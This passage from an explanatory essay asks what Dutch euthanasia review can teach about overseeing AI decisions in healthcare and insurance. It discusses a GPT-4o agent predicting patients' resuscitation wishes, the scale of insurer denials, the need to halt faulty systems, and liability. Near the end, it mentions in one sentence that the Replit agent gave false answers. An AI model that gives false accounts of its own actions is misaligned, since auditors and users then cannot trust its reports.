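Sim and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could represent a patient's wishes instead. They asked 15 people aged 41 to 68 to train an agent, built on the older model GPT-4o, on their own preferences. The participants then said whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart in five invented situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time.

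This doesn't show that the agent is better than a relative, because the two figures come from different studies. The participants had also just told the agent what they wanted, whereas a relative may have to rely on a conversation from years ago. Some of the choices may also have been easy to predict. If most people want resuscitation after a treatable infection and refuse it in their last weeks, a rule that used no information about the individual would be right for most people in both situations. A fairer test would have relatives and the agent predict the choices of the same patients, and compare both with such a rule.

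Even a perfect prediction of what someone would have said at 55 can't settle what should happen to her at 80, because she may have adapted to a life she once thought unbearable. Dutch doctors have to look for signs of current suffering, which an AI agent trained only on old statements can't supply. The 86.7% figure for resuscitation also can't be applied to euthanasia, because they are different decisions.

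### What carries over to AI decisions

The most useful feature to copy is the rule that doctors must report every case, whether or not anyone complains. If insurers had to send every refusal to an outside reviewer, the reviews would reveal errors that an appeals system misses because so few patients appeal. But the Dutch method would be hard to apply at the scale of health insurance. With 54 committee members and three on each case, the average member took part in about 625 judgments in 2025. Private Medicare insurers in the US denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, and reviewing those at the same pace would take about 15,000 members. The Dutch system has struggled with far fewer cases. After a staff shortage in 2024, it cancelled all committee meetings for two months to catch up.

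Faster decisions make the problem worse. A Dutch verdict took 37 days on average in 2025. At the 2023 rate, the American insurers would issue about 320,000 denials in that time, and one faulty rule could affect many of them before the first verdict arrived. An organisation that uses AI at that speed needs a way to stop the system while reviewers investigate.

Personal liability doesn't carry over directly to AI systems. A Dutch doctor knows that they can be prosecuted for breaking the rules or failing to report. An AI system can't be punished, so the law would have to place those duties on a person or company with the power to refuse or change the system's decisions. Otherwise the blame may fall on an employee who was expected to sign whatever the software produced.

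Reviewers can interview a doctor, which is how the Dutch committee learned about the woman's questioning looks. An AI system's answers may be false, as the Replit agent's were, but an auditor can rerun the software, which nobody can do with a doctor's judgment.

Most of the Dutch doctors who did not report their cases left them out because they did not consider the act euthanasia. A company could likewise leave out thousands of cases by saying that its software only guides the staff who decide, as NaviHealth said of its algorithm. The duty to report should therefore depend on facts an outsider can check, such as whether payment stopped within a few days of the date the software predicted.
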